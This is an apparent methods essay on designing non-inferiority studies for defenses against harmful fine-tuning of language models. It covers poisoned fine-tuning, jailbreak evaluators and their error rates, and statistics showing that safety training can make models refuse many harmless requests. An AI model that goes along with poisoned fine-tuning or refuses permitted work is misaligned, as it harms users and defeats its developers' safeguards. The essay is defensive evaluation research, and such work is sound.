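"Harmful score after fine-tuning" is too vague for a primary endpoint because it doesn't specify which models and tasks count, or what to do with a model that produces only gibberish. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) asks designers to settle such questions in an estimand, an exact description of the effect they want to estimate, before they choose their data and statistical methods. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) lists the five parts of an estimand as population, treatments, endpoint, summary measure and intercurrent events. An intercurrent event happens after treatment starts and either changes what a measurement means or makes it impossible, as when a patient takes an extra drug or dies.

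For a fine-tuning service that is considering a new defense, the estimand could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | LoRA fine-tuning jobs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, for school mathematics and dialogue summaries, with a poison ratio of 10% |
| Treatments | The new defense and Lisa, each with the same tuning budget |
| Endpoint | Harmful score: the share of unseen harmful prompts that get a usable answer (at least 0.5 on the StrongREJECT scale, explained below) |
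| Summary measure | Average harmful score with the new defense minus the average with Lisa, over all jobs and seeds |
| Intercurrent events | A model that no longer works gets the harmful score of the undefended model from the same job |

If a machine crashes halfway through a job, the result is missing, and the team can rerun the job with the same seed. But if training with the defense ruins the model, that is a finding about the defense, and rerunning with a luckier seed would hide it.

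The study also needs a rule for repairs. Suppose the provider repairs every fine-tuned model that fails a safety check. If the study scores the models after the repair, a poor defense may look almost as good as Lisa because the repair has removed most of the difference. ICH gives a similar warning about non-inferiority trials in which patients stop their assigned drug or take another one. Scoring the models before any repair avoids this problem, but scoring them afterward makes sense if the provider wants to know how well the defense and the repair work together.

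For open weights, the endpoint would be the most harmful result of an equal attack search.

### Four ways to score an answer

The simplest measure searches for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as harmful. Moderation classifiers, such as the BeaverTails model used to compute most harmful scores in the service setting, estimate whether a text is harmful. Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that both are weak substitutes for what researchers want to know, because an answer that doesn't refuse can still contain nothing useful, and a dangerous answer can use neutral language.

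A judge model is a general-purpose language model that reads the request, the answer and a written rubric. *DataShield* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o to rate each answer from 1 to 5 and counts ratings of 4 and 5 as unsafe. It then repeats the test with a second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

StrongREJECT also uses a judge model but gives a graded score. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, define it as

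score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the answer's specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and both ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer with a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625. Refusals and gibberish both score 0.

Souly and colleagues compared these measures with human judgment. Five people rated 1,361 answers that four models gave under 17 prompt-based attacks. The table uses a scale from 0 to 1, except in the last column, which shows how closely each measure's ranking of the 17 attacks matched the human ranking, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

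| Measure | Average bias | Average error | Average error when people saw some harm | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | +0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4 with a 1–5 rubric | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT with a judge model | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

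Matching refusal keywords greatly exaggerated harm and tended to rank the attacks backwards. OpenAI's moderation classifier had a smaller average error than the GPT-4 rubric, but only because most answers were harmless. It missed most of the harm that did occur. The BeaverTails classifier might do better.

StrongREJECT's developers ran this comparison themselves, but Mu later got similar results. On two sets of human-labeled answers, StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels 89.5% and 93.0% of the time. Only JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores them separately, did better (92.3% and 95.2%), and its developers had created one of the two sets. Agreement rates can make a judge look better than it is when few answers are harmful. In the second set, only 73 of 330 attacks had succeeded, so a judge that labeled every attack a failure would have been right 78% of the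 time. The JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, but 35% of the attacks it labeled successful had actually failed.

Safety tests also disagree about fine-tuned models. For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues measured how much harmfulness rose in 48 combinations of model and attack. The increases on StrongREJECT had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those on JailbreakBench, 0.66 with SafetyGap and 0.54 with Policy-Eval. If the increases roughly follow a joint normal distribution, two tests with a correlation of 0.71 agree about 76% of the time on which of two combinations had the larger increase. At 0.54 they agree about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Hossain and colleagues take these correlations as support for reporting StrongREJECT alone. That is reasonable for showing that tampering works, but not for ranking two similar defenses. Some of the disagreement may reflect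 real differences in model behavior, because the tests use different prompts.

Even two versions of StrongREJECT can give different results. With a judge model, the average score after malicious attacks was 0.85 for both CRL and the undefended model, so CRL seemed to do nothing. With a small scorer trained to imitate the judge, the average was 0.70 for CRL and 0.76 for the undefended model.

### What a judge's mistakes do to a comparison

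Suppose a judge misses a share FN of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share FP of harmless ones. If the true share of harmful answers is h, the judge will report

(1 − FN) × h + FP × (1 − h).

If a judge has the same error rates for two defenses, the reported difference between their harmful scores is the true difference times (1 − FN − FP), where FN is the share of harmful answers the judge misses and FP is the share of safe answers it flags. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the best available combination of judges missed 16.4% of hazardous answers to adversarial prompts and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates, true harmful scores of 10% and 30% would appear as 42% and 52%, reducing a 20-point difference to 9 points.

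Random mistakes therefore lower a study's assay sensitivity and make a false finding of non-inferiority more likely. In this example, a defense 20 points more harmful than its rival would appear to be within 10 points of it.

Error rates that differ between defenses are more dangerous, because they can create a difference where none exists. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human checks of 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT's small scorer had marked as harmful, of which only 1,437 were. On a balanced sample of these answers, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B when the harmful requests were undisguised. These figures look worse than they would in an ordinary test, because the sample left out every answer the first judge considered safe. Some of the attacks also made up to 10,000 attempts per prompt, which gives a judge many chances to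 make a mistake. But the study shows that a judge's accuracy can depend on which model it is judging, and a defense can change a model's answers too. Circuit Breakers, for instance, trains a model to respond to unsafe requests with meaningless text.

Ordinary fine-tuning can cause the same kind of judging error. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked their fine-tuned models 1,840 unsafe questions. A version of Qwen-3-4B trained on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, answered most of them with a single letter. Llama Guard 3, a moderation classifier from Meta, marked many of these letters as unsafe.

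Models that still write normal sentences pose a different problem, because safety measures can disagree about them. For models trained on Alpaca, Llama Guard's harmfulness rate and the compliance rate from SORRY-Bench's judge often led to different conclusions. The SORRY-Bench judge had agreed well with people in its original tests (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the two measures may capture different things. Fraser and colleagues found a similar split. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama complied with more unsafe requests, but its answers to hate-speech prompts were hardly more toxic on average.

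The wording of the rubric also affects the harmful score. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge with each one. DeepSeek V3's harmful score ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for identical answers. Clear differences between models remained, but models with similar scores often changed rank. Copyright prompts, a quarter of the total, probably account for most of the variation, since their harmful score moved by up to 39.6 points and no other category's moved by more than 5.4. A study can fix the exact wording in advance and leave out copyright prompts if copyright isn't a concern.

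A second LLM judge is a useful check but doesn't replace human labeling. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found prompts on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) sets a good example, with 600 human-labeled answers and a separate error rate for each model tested. A comparison of defenses could likewise report a separate error rate for each arm, using labels from people who don't know which defense produced which answer.

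### Models that no longer work

A broken model can look safe or dangerous depending on the measure. A keyword search for refusal phrases counts gibberish as harmful because it contains none, while StrongREJECT gives it a harm score of 0. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026), a study of methods that change a model's internal activity, counts an answer as harmful only if it is both unsafe and coherent. This avoids counting gibberish as harmful, but a model that produces only gibberish then looks perfectly safe.

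Suppose we test two defenses on the same ten fine-tuning jobs, eight easy and two hard. Defense A has a harmful score of 15% on the easy jobs, but on the hard ones its models break and score 0%. Defense B's models always work, and they score 12% on the easy jobs and 42% on the hard ones. The undefended model scores 60% on the hard jobs.

| Rule for broken models | Defense A | Defense B | Safer defense |
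|---|---|---|---|
| Use the score as it is | 12% | 18% | A |
| Exclude them | 15% | 18% | A |
| Compare only jobs where both models work | 15% | 12% | B |
| Count them as 100% harmful | 32% | 18% | B |
| Give them the undefended model's score | 24% | 18% | B |
| Require nine working models out of ten | Fails | 18% | B |

Excluding broken models makes the comparison unfair because it removes the two hard jobs from A's average but not from B's. Similarly, ICH rejects judging a treatment that may save lives by the average health of the survivors.

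Comparing only the jobs on which both defenses work is fairer. Researchers can run the same job with both defenses, which makes this comparison easier than in medicine, where a patient usually gets only one treatment and nobody knows how they would have done on the other. The comparison still ignores the broken models, so it works best as a secondary result.

Scoring a broken model as 100% harmful penalizes the defense, but the number is arbitrary, and one failure in ten runs can raise the average by as much as ten points. Giving the broken model the undefended model's score is easier to justify, because a customer would reject the broken model and the provider might have to train again without the defense. Setting a minimum capability relative to the original undefended model is also useful.

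All of this assumes that someone wants a working model. If an attacker fine-tunes open weights on harmful data and the resulting model produces gibberish, a defense such as SEAM has succeeded. In that setting, a collapse should count against a defense only if it happens before any attack or after harmless fine-tuning.

### The same average with different damage

An average can hide a few prompts that became much worse. Entesari and Fazlyab measure the damage to a prompt as the fall in the log-probability of its safe answer. They prove that the average damage can stay at or below any value μ while a share α of the prompts exceeds any larger threshold τ, as long as ατ < μ. The proof puts all the damage on that share.

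Take 100 prompts, an average damage of 0.2 and a threshold of 1:

| | Damage per prompt | Average | Prompts above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense C | 0.2 on all 100 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Defense D | 4 on five prompts, 0 on 95 | 0.2 | 5 |

With defense C, the safe answer becomes 18% less likely on every prompt (1 − e^−0.2). With defense D, it becomes 98% less likely on five of the 100 prompts and is unchanged on the rest. The average drop in log-probability is 0.2 in both cases, so C and D either both pass or both fail a limit on the average. If instead at most 2% of prompts may exceed the threshold, C passes and D fails.

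If no prompt improves, the average limits how many prompts can be badly damaged. An average of 0.2 means that at most 20% of the prompts can have damage of 1 or more, and at most 5% can have damage of 4 or more. But fine-tuning also makes some safe answers more likely, and then these limits no longer hold. For instance, 20 of 100 prompts could get worse by 4 while the other 80 improve by 0.75, and the average would still be 0.2.

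Log-probabilities only show how likely one particular safe text is, so a study should also examine the model's actual answers. It could collect ten answers to each prompt before and after fine-tuning and count the prompts with at least three more harmful answers than before. Some of these will be false alarms. A prompt with a steady 10% chance of a harmful answer would be counted about 3% of the time, so 300 such prompts would produce about nine false alarms. Comparing two sets of answers from the same model would show how many false alarms to expect.

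This kind of count works well as a secondary endpoint, but it should be the primary one if the defense claims to prevent the worst failures.

### Refusing harmless requests

The easiest way to lower a harmful score is to refuse more of everything. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to give safe answers to the adversarial prompts that most often defeated it. They also tried mixing in an equal number of harmless prompts that look like attacks, with helpful answers. The figures are percentages:

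| Training | Harmful prompts answered | Attack-like harmless prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Harmful prompts only | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Harmful and harmless prompts | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |

Readers can only weigh harmful answers against refusals if a study reports both. Training only on harmful prompts is clearly best in the first column, but it also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and the rest are plain harmless ones. Training only on harmful prompts would prevent about nine harmful answers and cause about 27,500 extra refusals, or roughly 2,900 for every harmful answer prevented. The mixed training would prevent about six harmful answers and cause roughly 1,500 extra refusals for each. Real customers might see fewer refusals, because even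 the plain prompts come from a safety dataset. Some harmful answers could also be bad enough to justify many refusals.

A defense can have the side effect of making a model refuse safe requests. A study can measure these refusals with XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and with a sample of ordinary requests. It needs to report the two results separately because prompts like those in XSTest are much rarer in normal use.

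### Requiring both safety and utility

A safety result can't substitute for a utility result. In TamperBench, changes in StrongREJECT and MMLU-Pro scores had a correlation of only −0.39, so one is a weak predictor of the other. MMLU-Pro is a decent quick check for wider utility loss. When tampering cut a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, scores for mathematics, programming, conversation and following instructions each fell by that much in 79% to 89% of cases. But one utility test may not be enough, since TAR lost far more in school mathematics than in general knowledge. A fine-tuning study also has to test the task the customer wanted the model fine-tuned for.

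A new defense should have to pass tests of its harmful score, its task accuracy and its refusals of harmless requests. Requiring all three passes doesn't raise the risk of a false success, whereas accepting any one would raise it from, say, 2.5% to 7.3% if the tests are independent. However, requiring all three makes good defenses fail more often. A good defense with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all three only 73% of the time, again assuming independence.

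Combining safety and utility into one score makes ranking easy, but it can reward a useless model. For example, if the score is the average of task accuracy and the percentage of harmful prompts that get no harmful answer, a model that refuses everything scores (0 + 100)/2 = 50. A model that has 35% accuracy and gives harmful answers to 40% of harmful prompts scores (35 + 60)/2 = 47.5, so it ranks below the model that refuses everything.

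The winner can also depend on the weights. In Entesari and Fazlyab's test of Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, their method was 3 points safer than SafeGrad but 9 points less accurate. If safety has weight w and accuracy has weight 1 − w, their method wins only when 3w > 9(1 − w), or w > 0.75. It therefore wins at w = 0.8 but loses at w = 0.7, and a reader who sees only the combined score can't tell that the result depends on the weights.

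## Setting a non-inferiority margin and the number of runs

A defense that costs less or preserves more accuracy than its rival may be worth adopting even if it is slightly less safe. The non-inferiority margin is the largest difference in safety that would be acceptable. It also largely determines how many training runs a study needs, because ruling out a small difference takes more runs than ruling out a large one.

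### The hypotheses and the rule for passing

Let d be the new defense's average harmful score minus the comparator's, so that a positive d means the new defense is less safe. With a margin M, the study tests two hypotheses:

- H₀: d ≥ M. The new defense is worse by at least the margin.
- H₁: d < M. It is worse by less than the margin, equal or better.

A non-inferiority test assumes at the start that the new defense is unacceptably worse, whereas a superiority test assumes only that it is no better. A new defense will therefore usually fail a non-inferiority test if the study is small or noisy. It passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference d is below the margin M. If the true difference is exactly M, the defense will pass by chance 2.5% of the time.

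A new defense can be non-inferior and still be demonstrably less safe, as when the margin is 5 points and the interval runs from 1 to 4 points worse. A paper should therefore report the interval as well as whether the defense passed.

### From the comparator's effect to a margin

FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole effect the comparator can be relied on to have over no treatment. Researchers usually take it from the lower end of a 95% confidence interval from earlier placebo-controlled trials. M2 is the largest acceptable loss against the comparator. It can never exceed M1, because a new drug that loses all of the comparator's effect is no better than a placebo.

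FDA gives the example of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had shown that streptokinase, the comparator, lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1, so M1 was 2.1 points. Clinicians judged that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in mortality larger than M2, and FDA approved the drug.

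Here is an invented case for a defense. Earlier experiments put the harmful score at 40% without a defense and 15% with the comparator. The effect is 25 points, with a 95% interval from 18 to 32, so M1 is 18. Keeping half of it gives a margin of 9. In the new study, the new defense is 3 points worse than the comparator, with an interval from 2 points better to 8 points worse. Whether it passes depends on the margin:

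| How the team set the margin | Margin, in points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reliable effect (M1) | 18 | Passes |
| Half of M1 | 9 | Passes |
| Half of M1, using a 99% interval for the earlier effect | 7.9 | Fails |
| A judgment that more than 5 extra points would be unacceptable | 5 | Fails |

The FDA suggests the 99% interval as a cautious option when the estimate of the comparator's effect comes from only one earlier trial. Most defenses have little more evidence than that for any particular model and task.

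Passing with a margin of 18 points shows only that the new defense is better than none. The comparator lowers the harmful score by at least 18 points and the new defense is at most 8 points worse, so at least 10 points of protection remain. This fixed-margin method combines the unfavorable ends of two intervals. The synthesis method instead combines the two sets of data into one estimate. The new defense's estimated effect over no defense is then 22 points, with an interval from about 13 to 31, whereas the fixed-margin method implies 10 to 34. The synthesis interval is narrower because both estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

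Weak evidence about the comparator can remove most of the advantage of a non-inferiority design. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, discuss a lung-cancer trial that compared pemetrexed with docetaxel, whose benefit was large but uncertain. To show that it kept half of that benefit, pemetrexed had to look about 1% better than docetaxel under the synthesis method and 14% better with a fixed margin, so it would have failed if the two drugs had performed identically.

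### How much loss is acceptable

Heart-disease trials now usually require keeping half of the comparator's effect, partly because a stricter rule would make them impractically large. That reason rarely applies to tests of defenses on small models. EMA also warns that setting the margin as a fraction of the comparator's effect does not by itself justify it clinically. If a drug works very well, losing half of its benefit may be disastrous for patients.

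The invented case has the same problem. A margin of 9 points allows the harmful score to rise from 15% to 24%, which means 60% more harmful answers. If a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a month, the comparator lets through 150. A margin of 9 points would allow up to 90 more, and a margin of 5 points up to 50 more. A provider can judge whether those increases are acceptable, which it can't do from "half of M1" alone.

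FDA and EMA disagree about whether a new drug's other advantages justify a wider margin. FDA allows a larger M2 if the drug has an important advantage, such as fewer serious side effects. EMA does not accept an assumed advantage as a reason to plan a trial with a wider margin. It recommends showing that the drug works and then testing the advantage separately.

EMA's approach suits defenses better. A team that expects its method to halve computing time can measure the saving in the same study. If the team widens the non-inferiority margin for safety in advance and the saving turns out to be small, it has accepted a less safe defense for little benefit.

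Utility needs its own margin, derived differently. The purpose of a defense is to lower the harmful score, so that score corresponds to a drug's effectiveness. Lost accuracy is more like a side effect, and FDA's guidance excludes comparisons of drug safety. EMA's draft covers them and calls for a judgment about how much extra risk is acceptable.

The choice of an accuracy margin can start from how much the customer gains by fine-tuning. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiment on school mathematics, ordinary LoRA raised accuracy from 45.9% to 68.5%. A margin of 2 percentage points would allow a defense to lose about 9% of that gain.

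### Does the comparator still work?

M1 comes from earlier studies, so it is valid only if the comparator has a similar effect in the new study. FDA calls this the constancy assumption, and its guidance uses warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, to show what kind of evidence supports it. Warfarin did better than placebo in all six placebo-controlled trials in patients with an irregular heartbeat, significantly so in five. In one trial, the patients had recently had a stroke or a warning sign of one, and the placebo group had far more strokes and clots than in the other trials, but warfarin still reduced the risk by a similar proportion.

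Defenses have no comparable record. Lisa had the most consistent benefit in the three 2026 papers that tested school mathematics at a poison ratio of 10%:

| Paper | Harmful score without a defense | Harmful score with Lisa | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 15.6% | 3.8% | 11.8 | 76% |
| Lu and colleagues | 71.1% | 40.4% | 30.7 | 43% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 51.0% | 42.9% | 8.1 | 16% |

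The average reduction is 16.9 points, but its 95% interval runs from −13 to 47 because there are only three studies and their results differ so much. The lower end is below zero, so these papers can't support any M1. Using the relative reduction instead doesn't help, because it varies almost fivefold. The papers used different models, which probably explains part of the variation, but a new study will often use yet another model.

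Booster's record is even weaker. ICH considers only a superiority result interpretable if an established drug more than occasionally fails to beat a placebo and nobody can explain why. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* makes the related point that, for treatments such as psychotherapy, a superiority trial is often a better use of money when there is no well-established standard treatment.

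Including an undefended model in the study removes much of this difficulty, because researchers can then measure the comparator's effect directly. They can set the margin from a small pilot with the same model, data and attack, then use new seeds for the main study. The constancy assumption then has to hold only between the pilot and the main study.

### Checking assay sensitivity

A non-inferiority result also requires assay sensitivity, which FDA ties to a difference of a given size, usually M1, between the comparator and a placebo. Suppose the attack in the new study is weak, and the undefended model has a harmful score of 23%, against 15% for the comparator. With enough runs, the undefended model would itself pass as non-inferior at a margin of 9 points, because it is only 8 points worse than the comparator.

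To guard against this, researchers can require the lower end of the interval for the comparator's effect to be above the margin. If it is not, the study has not shown non-inferiority, no matter how similar the two defenses look.

Careless execution can also hide a real difference. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if only 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of falsely finding non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Something similar would happen if a training script silently switched to the old defense whenever the new one crashed.

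Judge errors also affect the margin. At the error rates from the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, a true difference of 9 points would be measured as 4.1 points. If the team estimates M1 with the same judge, the margin shrinks along with the difference. But if the team decides it can accept at most 5 extra harmful answers per 100, it has to convert that figure to the judge's scale, which would give a margin of 2.3 points at those error rates.

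### Points or ratios

A margin in points can become too generous when the undefended harmful score falls. Trials of streptokinase's successors had this problem because mortality after heart attacks was falling even without the drug, so the same relative benefit saved fewer lives per 100 patients. For tenecteplase, a later clot-dissolving drug, the FDA set the margin as a ratio instead.

The comparator in that trial, alteplase, had cut the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the risk with placebo. Keeping half of that reduction meant a risk of at most 0.89 times the risk with placebo, so the risk with tenecteplase could be at most 0.89/0.78 = 1.14 times the risk with alteplase. The trial's upper limit for this ratio was 1.104, so tenecteplase passed.

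The poison ratio can change a defense's results in the same way. Suppose the comparator in the invented case always cuts the harmful score by 62.5%. With less poison in the data, the undefended model scores 16% and the comparator 6%. The original 9-point margin would now allow the new defense to lose nine tenths of the comparator's 10-point effect. That margin originally allowed the score to rise from 15% to 24%, a factor of 1.6. Applying the same factor to 6% gives a limit of 9.6%, which is a margin of 3.6 points.

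A margin stated as a ratio is hard to test when harmful scores are low. If the comparator's harmful score is 1%, a ratio of 1.6 leaves a margin of 0.6 percentage points, and a study would need a very large number of answers to test it. A team that expects scores this low could state the margin in percentage points and justify it separately for each poison ratio.

### How small losses accumulate

A fixed margin also allows safety to drift downward over several studies. Suppose each new defense becomes the comparator for the next, every margin is 9 points, and each defense is truly 8 points worse than the one before:

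| Method | Harmful score | Loss against the previous defense | Loss against the original comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparator | 15% | – | – |
| First successor | 23% | 8 | 8 |
| Second successor | 31% | 8 | 16 |
| Third successor | 39% | 8 | 24 |
| No defense | 40% | – | 25 |

Given enough runs, all three successors would pass, although the last offers almost no protection. Medical researchers call this biocreep.

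Small studies would usually detect steps this large. With ten runs per arm and the noise estimate used below, a defense that is 8 points worse has about an 8% chance of passing. Smaller steps are more dangerous because each study is likely to miss them. A defense that is 3 points worse would pass about 90% of the time, and eight such steps also add up to an increase from 15% to 39%.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated how often biocreep would occur with drugs. Each simulated series had one placebo-controlled trial followed by ten non-inferiority trials, with 500 patients per arm. New drugs had to keep half of the comparator's effect. Biocreep was rare except when the constancy assumption failed, such as when the share of patients who could benefit fell from 95% to 45% over the series.

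This is only partly reassuring for defenses. In several of the simulations, the next comparator was always the approved drug with the highest estimated benefit, which leaves less room for drift, but researchers who test defenses don't always choose the strongest defense as the comparator. Their comparators also lose effectiveness when models and attacks change, and the simulated drugs drifted when comparators lost effectiveness.

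Wide margins add to the risk. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, suggests that researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials.

Recalculating the margin for each new comparator slows the drift without stopping it. If every successor keeps exactly half of its predecessor's effect, the original 25-point effect shrinks to about 3 points after three steps. A better solution is to keep comparing new methods with the original one. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses trials of migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original comparator's placebo-controlled trials. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* proposes using the same high-quality comparator throughout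 a network of trials.

Both ideas are easy to apply to defenses because old methods can be rerun. In the example, the first successor's true loss of 8 points is within the margin of 9. The second successor is 16 points worse than the original comparator, so it would almost certainly fail.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The number of runs depends on how much the estimated difference would vary if researchers repeated the study. Suppose each arm has R training runs and every model answers the same P prompts. The variance of the estimated difference is approximately

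[σ²(new) + σ²(old)]/R + [τ²(new) + τ²(old) − 2ρ × τ(new) × τ(old)]/P.

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs of one defense on a fixed set of prompts, including generation noise. τ measures how much each defense's average harmfulness varies from prompt to prompt, and ρ is the correlation between the two defenses across prompts.

If both defenses tend to fail on the same prompts, ρ is high and the prompt term becomes small. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) uses a similar correction in a non-inferiority test for two models that answer the same questions. It treats the trained models as fixed, so its formula has no training term. The test can show whether one particular model is non-inferior to another, but not whether one defense is non-inferior to another, because a defense produces a different model with each seed.

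Using the same prompts for both defenses can determine whether a study is feasible. With 440 shared prompts, τ = 0.30 for both defenses and ρ = 0.8, the prompt term adds a standard error of 0.9 points. If each defense answered its own set of 440 prompts, the term would add 2.0 points. More training runs wouldn't reduce this error, because R doesn't appear in the prompt term.

The training term is enough for a claim about the 440 test prompts, and the prompt term matters only if the conclusion is meant to cover other harmful requests.

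### How many training runs

If both defenses have the same σ and the prompts are fixed, the number of runs per arm is approximately

R = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (M − d)².

The value 1.96 corresponds to the 95% interval, and 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is d. Planners often set d to 0, which assumes that the two defenses are equally safe.

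The cautious estimate of σ from Fraser and colleagues' repeated runs is 0.039. With a margin of 5 points, R is 2 × 0.039² × 7.85/0.05² = 9.6, so the study needs 10 runs per arm. Other assumptions give very different numbers:

| Margin, in points | True difference | σ, in points | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | 3.9 | 3 |
| 5 | None | 3.9 | 10 |
| 5 | None | 2.2 | 4 |
| 5 | New defense 2 points better | 3.9 | 5 |
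| 5 | New defense 2 points worse | 3.9 | 27 |
| 2 | None | 3.9 | 60 |

Adding the prompt term from the earlier example, with shared prompts, raises the standard case from 10 runs to 13.

The margin has the strongest effect on the number of runs, since halving it quadruples them. EMA calls it bad practice to choose whatever margin the budget allows, and says researchers should instead admit that a feasible trial can't answer the question. For small models, 60 runs in each of three arms would take only 180 hours if each run takes an hour.

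The values of σ in this table come from models without a defense. In Nguyen and colleagues' repeats under longer training, the standard deviation was 14.8 points for RepNoise and about 1.7 for BECON. With those values, a comparison with a 5-point margin would need about 70 runs of each defense. It would also work with 76 runs of RepNoise and only 10 of BECON, because BECON's average is already precise after a few runs.

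A pilot with both defenses would reveal such a difference before the main study. The pilot should have more than three seeds, and a planner should use a value toward the high end of the pilot's estimated range. The final analysis should exclude the pilot runs. EMA advises against changing the sample size during a non-inferiority trial unless special statistical methods control the error rate. Adding a few seeds whenever the interval just misses the margin would give a bad defense repeated chances to pass.

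### Corrections for small samples

The multiplier 1.96 is correct only if researchers know σ. With few runs, they have to estimate it from the same data, and an estimate that is too low makes the interval too narrow. Student's t distribution corrects for this with a larger multiplier. With ten runs per arm, the multiplier is 2.10, and the power falls from slightly above 80% to about 77%. The standard case therefore needs 11 runs per arm to restore the power.

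With three runs per arm, which is common in defense papers, the confidence interval's multiplier is 2.78. A team that used 1.96 would accept a defense whose true difference is exactly at the margin about 6% of the time, more than twice the intended 2.5%. With the correct multiplier and a σ of 3.9 points, the interval typically extends nearly 9 points on each side of the estimate. At a margin of 5 points, a defense exactly as safe as the one it is compared with would pass only 23% of the time.

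Collecting more answers from each model doesn't make up for having few runs. Ten models that each answer 440 prompts produce 4,400 answers per arm, but all the answers from one model are affected by the same random variation in its training. If the harmful score is 15% and a team treats all the answers as independent, it gets a standard error of 0.8 points for the difference. With a σ of 3.9 points, the correct standard error is 1.7 points, so the team's confidence interval would be less than half as wide as it should be.

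Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (*PRISM*, 2026) address a similar problem that arises with prompts. They tested ways of changing a model's internal activity to influence whether it uses software tools for harmful requests. Each condition produced 800 answers from only 40 scenarios, each run in five languages with four seeds. To calculate their intervals, they repeatedly drew whole families of related scenarios at random, keeping all translations and repeated answers together. A study of defenses can do the same with training runs, drawing each model together with all its answers. With only three models per arm, however, this resampling is unreliable, and a t interval based on each model's average score is safer.

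### Corrections for several comparisons

A study with three rivals or three tasks gives the new defense three chances to pass. If the team will claim success after any one pass, the simplest fix is to divide the permitted error by three, from 2.5% to 0.83%. The multiplier then rises from 1.96 to 2.39, and the standard case needs 13 runs per arm instead of 10, before the small-sample correction. Holm's method is less strict overall because it applies the 0.83% limit only to the strongest result, then 1.25% to the next and 2.5% to the last, stopping at the first failure.

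As with separate tests of safety and utility, no correction is necessary if the new defense has to pass every comparison. The same is true if the team tests hypotheses in a fixed order and stops when one fails. A natural order would be:

1. The comparator is safer than no defense.
2. The new defense is non-inferior to the comparator.
3. The new defense is safer than the comparator.

The FDA allows a test for superiority after one for non-inferiority, without adjustment for multiple testing, when there is one primary endpoint and one dose. The EMA wants the order of the tests stated in advance as part of a formal testing procedure, because secondary endpoints can raise the error rate. Stating the order takes almost no effort, so a study may as well meet the EMA's stricter rule.

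Switching from a superiority claim to a non-inferiority claim is much harder to justify. If a team sets out to show that its defense is safer and fails, it can't simply claim non-inferiority, because it would have to choose a margin after seeing the confidence interval. Neither regulator normally accepts a margin chosen that way.

### Margins in machine-learning papers

Non-inferiority tests have begun to appear in machine-learning research, usually for accuracy. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) studies models that choose among options written by the user and return a probability for each. In one experiment, training a model on text with typing errors improved its accuracy on such text with no loss on clean text, judged by a 2-point margin set in an analysis plan written before the runs.

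Brom also tested how many labeled examples an open model, Laya, needed to become non-inferior to Jev, a commercial one. The number ranged from 250 to 8,000 across different kinds of text, and on one dataset, LIAR2, no number tried was enough. Reporting the trade-off this way is useful because it tells developers how much labeled data they would need to switch to the open model. A team could similarly report how many safety examples a cheap defense needs to become non-inferior to an expensive one. Since every number tried is another chance to pass, the team would have to correct for multiple testing or test the numbers in a fixed order.

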